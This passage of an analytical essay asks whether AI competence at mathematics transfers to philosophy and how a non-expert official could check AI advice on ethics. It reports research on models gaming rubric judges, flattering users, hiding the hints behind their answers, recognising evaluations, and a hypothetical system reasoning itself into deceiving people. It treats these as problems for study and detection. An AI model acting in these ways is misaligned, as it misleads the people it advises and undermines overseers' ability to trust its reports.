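Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan credited to Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI. The plan relies on skill at checkable questions carrying over to philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One constitution might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. Developers would compare the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then use the best performer to answer questions that can't be checked. They could also combine the answers of several top performers, so that no single system's quirks determine the result.

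In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes testing rules of reasoning rather than choosing among rival superintelligences. He starts from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow written principles. These could be rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would judge the evidence the same way if it favoured the other political side. Researchers would measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with knowable answers, and keep the rules that improve it.

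Shulman's example of a rule with a proven record comes from scientific publishing. Under Registered Reports, a journal decides whether to accept a study from its plan, before anyone knows the results. He says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, whereas Registered Reports hold up about as often as their statistics imply. People could see that the rule worked without judging each study's conclusion.

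Shulman adds that the set of rules should be small and simple, because a huge one could just list the answers its designers wanted. Researchers should also train an AI to deceive them while obeying all the rules, and tighten the rules until the AI fails. Before applying the rules to harder topics, they would check whether a system that followed them could have predicted discoveries such as quantum mechanics from earlier evidence. He thinks this would probably be far better than the way people approach such topics now.

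The second safeguard would hinder a persuader, but checkable questions may not distinguish between the rules that matter most in ethics. Suppose two systems differ only in what they do when a general principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. The principle might be that a policy is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and the intuition might be that it is wrong to create people who will have terrible lives. One system gives up the principle and the other the intuition. If they do equally well at mathematics and forecasting, the official has no reason to prefer either.

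A clear winner might be even more misleading. Mathematicians count the whole numbers and the even numbers as equally many because the two can be paired off one to one, though most people find it obvious that there are more whole numbers. A contest with many such questions would reward systems for overriding intuitions. Mathematicians can tell from a proof when to reject an intuition, but in ethics, intuitions about cases may be much of the evidence, so a system that had learned to discard them could go badly wrong.

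Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, but thinks the plan would get us about as close to the right answers as we can get. In the comments on the Forethought page, one reader objects that we should use careful argument to adjust for the differences, instead of only extrapolating from performance on checkable questions. A reply suggests also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader answers that we should also ask whether the systems' rules are plausible in themselves. That seems right, but somebody has to judge which rules are plausible, and the official can't do that any better than she can judge the six pages.

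### Where would the ladder pass on an error?

The essay's "escalating ladder", in which each generation of AI models grades a slightly better one, depends less on checkable questions. An undetected error spreads when developers use the grades to train models.

Suppose the human philosophers all miss a fallacy, and slightly prefer essays that contain it because those essays read more smoothly. Training a model on their grades makes the fallacy more common in its essays. That model grades the next one, and is unlikely to mark down a mistake it makes itself. If 20% of the first model's essays contain the fallacy and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.2, about 61% will contain it after ten rounds, even though the grades could rise throughout.

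Random grading mistakes are less dangerous than a consistent bias towards one flaw, because they tend to cancel out over many essays. Philosophers could also keep a private collection of arguments with planted errors and test every generation of graders on it. They would notice if the graders got worse at catching familiar fallacies, but they couldn't plant a fallacy that none of them had noticed.

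The ladder also works only if good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce, which isn't true of every intellectual task. Confirming that a chess move is the best available may require analysing all the others, which is as much work as finding the move. Assessing an argument in ethics could be similar if the argument's strength depends on the best objection, the best reply to that objection, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog allows that recognizing good philosophy may eventually stop being easier than producing it.

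The essay also expresses the hope that enough competence will reveal moral truth, much as enough competence in biology lets someone see that evolution happened. But biologists could use fossils and experiments to correct their mistakes. A ladder of graders has no similar check unless developers keep adding tests with known answers, and those tests are hardest to find in ethics.

### What did evolution select for?

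The essay's best argument for transfer is an analogy with people. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, not for being right about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem. People still acquired a general ability to reason, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks they have used it to learn some philosophy, for example that logical positivism is false. Training an AI system on mathematics and code might similarly produce an ability that works in philosophy, even if nobody rewards the system for philosophy.

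Even if people are good at ethics only because moral truths depend on human attitudes, the essay answers, that can't explain their knowledge of other philosophical questions, such as whether God exists. This assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, which a sceptic about transfer may doubt. Evolution also probably shaped some moral feelings directly, rather than only through general reasoning, because our ancestors lived in groups and depended on one another's help. A system trained on equations would not get those feelings the same way. The essay points out that it could pick up the corresponding intuitions from human writing. They would then come from the writing rather than from its skill at equations.

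Carlsmith gives a more direct reason to expect some transfer. He thinks much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear reasoning, together with logic, attention to the facts, and habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simple theories. Philosophy also draws on the analytical skill of lawyers and the sensitivity to language of poets and novelists. Developers can train a system in all of these. For example, the argument on page four of the official's document leaves out babies already on the way. This is a plain mistake in logic, and a system that is good at logic should find it.

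Another of the essay's examples shows where this kind of transfer might stop. People know that stars go on existing after they move too far away for anyone to check. One Forethought commenter replies that we know this from physics, which is well tested and gives no special role to the edge of what we can see. Physicists have tested their theory on nearby stars, and the same theory covers the distant ones. The commenter thinks ethics is no different, but no one has a theory of ethics that has passed tests on easy cases and also covers how much the unborn should count.

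### Starting points and feedback

A system can also reason flawlessly from bad starting points. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reflection may only make a person's beliefs more coherent, so that someone who starts with the wrong intuitions ends up consistently wrong, but argues that training for superintelligence might produce better intuitions too. People tend to neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a system good at checkable questions would probably lose that bias. That would help with mistakes about numbers, but it is less clear how it would help with a basic moral disagreement, such as whether someone who doesn't exist yet has any claim to hospital care.

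Carlsmith suggests another reason why transfer might fail in ethics. Different alien species would plausibly reason in similar ways about whether a new technology is safe, because those who reason badly suffer for it. An AI system might therefore learn these methods while training for something else. But if the way humans extend moral concepts is partly specific to humans, there is no reason to expect a system to learn it from training on mathematics. On this view, developers would have to teach it from examples of good human reasoning.

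Forethought also published an interview with Wei Dai about whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai has argued that people have workable accounts of how mathematics and science make progress, but not of how philosophy does. He adds that the methods look different on the surface, so he would find it suspicious if the same training worked equally well for philosophy as for mathematics and science. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, thinks that philosophy is a science and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another.

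If Williamson is right, transfer would be less surprising. But even if philosophy is a science, ethics lacks the feedback that corrects mistakes in most sciences, so Dai's worry seems more serious there than in the philosophy of logic or probability.

### Skill and attitude in Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is a good place to check whether skill carries over, because experts agree on the answers to some of its questions and disagree on others. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's that separates the first kind, *capability questions*, from the second, *attitude questions*. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the set and gives examples of both kinds.

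In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People who would take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to favour cooperating, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice. People who would take both boxes tend to favour defecting, because neither copy's choice can affect the other's.

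One capability question is whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before she plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Such a question can have a right answer even for people who disagree about Newcomb's problem. Suppose Alice knows that she will take both boxes if she can see inside them, and otherwise only the one that may hold a million dollars. The predictor knows this too, and fills the boxes after seeing whether she has put on the mask. She gets a thousand dollars without the mask and a million with it, so one-boxers and two-boxers would both tell her to buy it at any price below $999,000.

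The distinction between the two kinds of question isn't perfectly sharp. For example, one of the paper's attitude questions asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks, given that a gene causes both, but most people would say no whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

With this set, a researcher can test whether systems that do better on the capability questions also agree more with each other on the attitude questions. If they do, skill may be influencing their views on disputed matters. But the shared view could still be wrong, and the systems may have learned it from the same texts. Two systems that answer the whole set at random agree about 34% of the time, and two skilled systems will agree far more often just by getting the capability questions right, so the researcher should count agreement only on the attitude questions. Answers from 2024 models are weak evidence about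 current ones, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with each new generation.

### What happens when developers train on mathematics?

Recent experiments test transfer more directly. They mostly use reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer is correct.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that succeeded in mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, teaching one to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and rewarding another for correct answers. Average scores on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 49.8% for the imitating copy and 53.8% for the rewarded copy. On four tests that need little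 reasoning, such as following instructions, the imitating copy's average fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the rewarded copy's rose to 53.2%.

So transfer depends on how developers train a model as well as on what they train it on. However, about 60% of the rewarded copy's gain on the last four tests came from one test, and every test in the study had an answer key.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, either mathematics problems or ordinary conversation. A checking program scored some copies, and a *reward model*, which predicts human preferences, scored others. For open-ended requests, the table shows how often an AI judge preferred the copy's answer to one by an early version of GPT-4.

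| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checking program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics more than doubled the score on open-ended requests, but left it well below the score from training on conversation. More checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored only 65.0%. The copy trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics, so transfer in that direction was almost complete.

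The official can't tell from this how much reasoning carried over to open-ended requests. The untrained model had not learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement may come from learning to answer requests properly. The extra gain from the reward model is also a gain in approval, and training for approval is how Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead people. The gain persisted when Yin and colleagues discounted length and formatting, and when they used a different AI judge, but a model that had only become more persuasive could also have passed both checks.

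*RLPR* (2025) extends this kind of training to subjects where no program can mark the answers. The method rewards a model when its reasoning makes a reference answer more probable. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, which on the official's question would just be that person's opinion.

Studies of moral reasoning are closer to the non-expert's problem. *MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons about a moral problem as well as what it concludes. Among leading models, those scores correlated only weakly (−0.115 to 0.429) with scores for mathematics, programming, general reasoning and popularity with users. The models averaged 85.1% on avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% on the logical process of moral reasoning, their worst area. This counts somewhat against the idea that logical skill is what carries over. So does Cooper and colleagues' finding that "thinking" modes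 barely improved models' ratings of critiques.

This evidence against transfer isn't decisive. Leading models are all good at mathematics, and a skill can matter a great deal without explaining the differences among people or models that all have it, just as height explains little about which professional basketball player is best. Low scores may also reflect how researchers ask the questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, with better prompting and test conditions, even some smaller models did well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning.

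High scores are open to doubt too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) hypothesizes that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". The models' explanations reflected the same stage of moral development whether a dilemma was about harm, property or loyalty. The paper takes this as a sign that they weren't responding to the structure of each problem, but says that only evidence from inside the models could establish the hypothesis. A person with firm principles might also argue in the same mature way about everything. There would be stronger evidence of ventriloquism if a model kept giving the same reasons after someone changed a fact that should have made them irrelevant.

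### What would count as evidence?

A better experiment would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on checkable problems in mathematics, programming and forecasting, and the second for just as long on something that needs little reasoning, such as copying a style of writing. Both would then look for planted flaws in new philosophical arguments and rate critiques that philosophers had already rated. Markers would see any written answers in the same plain style, without being told which copy wrote them.

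The scores for each skill would matter more than the total. Suppose the first copy catches 80% of invalid steps and the second 60%, but both recognize about half of the counterexamples that seriously damage a premise. Then skill at logic has transferred but judgment about premises has not, and the official's question depends mostly on premises. If the first copy were also much better at recognizing those counterexamples, and kept improving with more checkable training, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If its philosophy scores levelled off early while its mathematics kept improving, she would learn little more from a very high mathematics score than from a good one.

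Researchers could test Shulman's proposal by giving one model twenty different sets of rules and ranking the sets by accuracy on mathematics and forecasts. They would then check whether the same sets do best on questions that looked unanswerable until proof or experiment settled them. With only twenty sets, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. A strong correlation would support the proposal, though mostly for the kinds of question that end up in mathematics or science. For ethics, researchers would have to ask philosophers on both sides of a dispute to rate the arguments that each set of rules produces, so the test would again rely on experts.

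The official could also check what each of the few best sets of rules implies about people not yet born. If sets that treat intuitions very differently still give the same answer, her choice among them matters less. If they give opposite answers, she can't use their success on checkable questions to decide which to believe.

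## Does passing the tests show that an AI will give its honest best answer?

Even if skill at checkable questions carries over to philosophy, a system may not use that skill when it advises the official. The model that wrote her six pages could pass every test described so far and still have recommended the third option because its developer trained it to favour compromises, or because something in her request suggested that she would like one.

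Carlsmith separates *capability*, being good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, from *disposition*, the tendency to do philosophy that way. He worries more about disposition, because a system that is better than people at everything will be better at philosophy too. A very advanced system would know how people would extend their idea of manipulation to an unfamiliar case, but it might not act on that knowledge. Philosophy could also make a system's disposition worse. Carlsmith imagines a system that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that something else outweighs it, and begins to deceive people.

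The signals in the earlier sections mainly measure capability. A sealed list shows which objections a system can foresee when asked, but not whether it will mention them when they count against its own advice. Competence can also make misleading advice harder to detect, because a skilled advocate knows which objection would most weaken its case and can draw the reader's attention away from it without leaving an obvious gap.

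There is some evidence of this in older models. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models questions with and without a hint about which answer the user or an authority preferred. The hints had more effect on questions without a right answer. Reasoning step by step usually made the models less likely to adopt the suggested answer, but on questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had first answered correctly, it switched to the user's wrong answer 17% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 8% without it. When reasoning did lead a model to the suggested answer, the model sometimes defended that answer with invented facts or, on questions without a right answer, with a one-sided argument that ignored the trade-offs. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, also found models that followed a hint and justified the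 answer without mentioning the hint. Measuring the models' internal activity after they had reasoned detected this better than having another AI read the reasoning, so the official couldn't rely on reading it herself.

### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how this happens in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to copy its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers to score well with a copy. At first, the answers' scores rose with both the copy and the large reward model. With more optimization, the copy's scores kept rising while the large model's fell.

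The simplest method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the copy scored highest. The gain in quality, as judged by the large model, then followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that depend on factors such as the size of the copy. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would reduce that gain by about a third, even though the copy would score the chosen answer higher.

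Ordinary random error would not have this effect. Suppose a test score is a system's true quality plus random noise, and both follow normal curves with the same spread. A system that scores 20 points above average is then probably only about 10 points better than average. A higher score would still indicate a better system, whereas in the experiment higher scores eventually meant worse answers.

For questions with no answer key, developers often train a model on a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to other medical questions. The training judge's scores climbed to 72%, while those from a stronger judge, made by another company and not used in training, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. With science rubrics, the stronger judge's scores fell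 more than 21 points from their peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced that fall to about 16 points. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but a constant bias couldn't explain why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the criteria that a model had newly learned to meet, according to the judge used to train it. When that judge was weak, the share of these criteria that three stronger models all considered unmet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's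 answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

A rubric for philosophy essays might ask whether the author states and answers the strongest objection. A model could learn to write "the strongest objection is" before a weak one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model increasingly claimed, as training went on, to have met the criteria even when the requested explanation was missing.

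### How much do secret tests help?

The official can keep some of her tests secret from developers, much as Yang and colleagues kept their second judge out of training. A model that does well on the published tests but badly on the secret ones has probably learned the tests rather than the subject.

A secret test becomes less informative each time a developer acts on the result. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ method only selected the highest-scoring answer, without further training the language model, and quality still fell in the end. A developer who enters twenty versions of a model and releases whichever one passes is selecting among whole models in the same way. One version may pass by luck, just as one of fifty companies could if all their systems only guessed. The official should therefore limit how often a developer can enter, report only passes and failures, and retire questions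 after using them.

Keeping tests secret also doesn't remove a blind spot they share with the published ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Likewise, neither set of tests would detect a fallacy that philosophers overlook.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports all six models it studied distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test, but the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also mentions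 an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The official can make her tests look like ordinary requests from her ministry, but the model may still recognize them as tests.

### When do three tests count as one?

Several imperfect tests can add up to strong evidence if they err in different ways. Suppose 90% of competent systems and 30% of incompetent ones pass each of three tests, giving each test a likelihood ratio of 3. If the results are independent within each group, 73% of competent systems and 2.7% of incompetent ones pass all three. The combined ratio is then 27, which would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 87%. But if one underlying skill decides all three results, every system that passes one test passes the others, so the combined ratio is still 3 and her estimate rises only to 43%.

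Partial overlap can weaken the combined evidence nearly as much. Suppose one in five incompetent systems has absorbed enough philosophical writing to pass every test, and the rest pass each test 12.5% of the time by luck. Then 30% of incompetent systems still pass any given test, but about 20% pass all three, so the combined ratio is only 3.6. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above 5, because the same fifth of incompetent systems would pass those too.

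Researchers have used factor analysis to estimate how far a few underlying abilities might account for the variation in models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 90% for 19 models on five tests, though scores on a programming test and a knowledge test were almost uncorrelated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation, and another that found several distinct abilities.

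The official needs to know whether the *incompetent* systems that pass one of her tests are the same ones that pass the others, and these figures don't measure that. Strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything, so scores would be correlated across all models even if the tests failed in completely different ways.

Some of the signals in this report plausibly depend on the same skill. Wide reading of philosophers could help a system predict their opinions, pass as a supporter of their views and foresee their standard objections. Skill at logic helps it stay consistent, find invalid steps and answer questions that a proof has settled. Charm helps whenever people rate what it writes, including its essays and objections that no expert had raised. The official will therefore learn more by testing a system on a new survey of philosophers' opinions and a theorem proved last week than by testing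 it on two surveys.

She could also measure the overlap directly by giving the whole set of tests to known impostors, such as models trained only to imitate philosophers or to persuade. If none of 50 varied impostors passes everything, the true pass rate for impostors like these is probably below 6%. If it is, and 73% of competent systems would pass, the combined ratio is at least 12. But this estimate covers only the kinds of impostor she thought to include.

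### Do separately built models make separate mistakes?

The official might instead put her question to several companies' models and see whether they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one set and 42% in the other. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

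Voting may not help when models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Part of the reason may be that some wrong options are easy to mistake for the right one, but shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence whatever their cause.

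Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. If the second model is wrong in 70% of the cases where the first is wrong, an agreed answer is right only 74% of the time. In Goldman's formula, the second model's agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 2.3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

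A model's agreement with itself can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered the same questions 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the difficult science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. In a smaller exploratory comparison, GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

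Researchers can count how often AI models give the same answer to a philosophical question, but not how often they make the same error. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about human nature, morality and the world. The models agreed on about half. They disagreed most on questions such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only the two Chinese models endorsed collectivism. In *MillStone* (2025), models were nearly unanimous on 24% of controversial issues and disagreed on many others.

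This uniformity is easy to exaggerate. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier paper for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

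The official may learn more when the models disagree. If they were trained on much the same text and still reach different conclusions about the unborn, she knows that at most one is right, and can ask each model which step the others got wrong.

### Comparing a system with itself

The official can also use consistency checks to test whether the model gives its honest best answer. She repeats a question, changing only something that might lead the model to hold back or flatter her. If the answer changes, the cause is probably not a lack of ability.

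She could start by presenting the third option to the model as its own earlier recommendation and asking for the strongest argument against it. In a separate conversation, she could present the same text as a rival's recommendation and ask for the same thing. Philosophers would then rate both arguments without knowing which is which. If they repeatedly give the argument against the rival's recommendation 0.8 out of 1 and the argument against the model's own 0.5, the model is holding back arguments it could have made. The philosophers don't have to agree on whether the recommendation is right.

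*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) provides reason to expect such a difference. The researchers gave eight models moral dilemmas and told them that someone held a particular view. The view generally influenced the models more when the researchers falsely presented it as the model's own earlier answer.

Next, the official could test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by reversing which answer she seems to favour. In the procedure from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the examiner asks a question in three neutral wordings, five times each, and keeps it only if the model gives the same answer at least four times out of five under every wording. She then adds an opinion opposite to the model's answer ("I think the author is in the wrong") and asks five more times. If the model adopts that opinion at least four times, she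 counts the case as sycophantic. In one example, a model judged someone who didn't tip when collecting food to be blameless in 14 of 15 neutral trials, but condemned him in four of five trials after the user condemned him.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on questions about philosophy, politics and language technology, each with two possible answers. After users described their background and beliefs, the finished models sided with them 92% to 94% of the time on average. A model that ignored the user would do so about half the time if users favoured each answer equally often. The models already sided with users about 72% of the time after their initial training on text, and 80% to 92% of the time after learning from example conversations. Further training on people's preferences raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine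 comparisons (three measures for each model), by 4.2 points on average. Avoiding training on people's preferences is therefore not enough to prevent sycophancy.

Larger models also shift their judgments. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they judged an act or opinion differently when replying to its author than when assessing it independently. According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), arguing one side at length triggered sycophancy two to three times as often as asking directly, although some models resisted. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy was higher when users made statements instead of asking questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person.

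The official could also describe one conflict from both sides, writing once as a patient whose treatment the hospital has cut to pay for repairs, and once as a parent whose future child the repairs would protect. If the model tells each of them that the hospital should put their interests first, its two answers conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it *moral sycophancy* when a model takes the side of whoever is telling the story. The official should run the check on the version her ministry will use, because sycophancy can depend on how people access a model.

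### What do these checks miss?

A model that always promotes the same conclusion passes every reversal check. If its developer trained it to favour compromises, it will recommend the third option whatever the official seems to want. Asking the model for the strongest case against its recommendation is a better test for this bias, but it won't work if training also taught the model to argue only weakly against any compromise, including a rival's.

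A model can also be sycophantic without changing its verdict. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists examples such as leaving out an unwelcome concern or matching the user's level of certainty. So when the official compares answers across framings, she should also check whether the model states the same confidence and raises the same objections each time. She can do this without knowing which objections are good.

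How far a model's answer shifts also depends on the size of the disagreement. In one of Wang and Koch's experiments, models read an argument for a position one or two points from their own on a seven-point scale, and their average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When the position was four or more points away, their average answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way. An official who tests a model only with extreme opinions might think it holds firm, even though milder opinions would change its answer.

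A model may be right to change its answer when a respected philosopher disagrees with it, because the disagreement is some evidence against the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source, so some apparent flattery may be a response to the claim itself. The official should therefore test with bare preferences, which give the model no new reason to change its mind. Even a model that never changes its answer isn't necessarily independent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that holds its answer firmly may keep it while giving the user's opinion as much weight as a model that switches.

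The official also can't replace these checks with her own sense of whether a model is flattering her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If developers train on the checks, Goodhart's law applies again, and a model could learn to ignore everything users say, including good objections.

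If the model keeps recommending the third option in every framing and argues well against it on request, it may have a good case, or training may have fixed the conclusion. The developer could help outsiders investigate by letting them put the question to versions saved at different stages of training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 70B in this way. After initial training on text, the model rated how good and safe the world is within the human range, but the version with further training gave significantly lower ratings. If the preference for the third option also appeared between one saved version and the next, investigators would know which training data to examine. They would still have to find out whether those data had taught the model to reason better or simply to prefer compromises.
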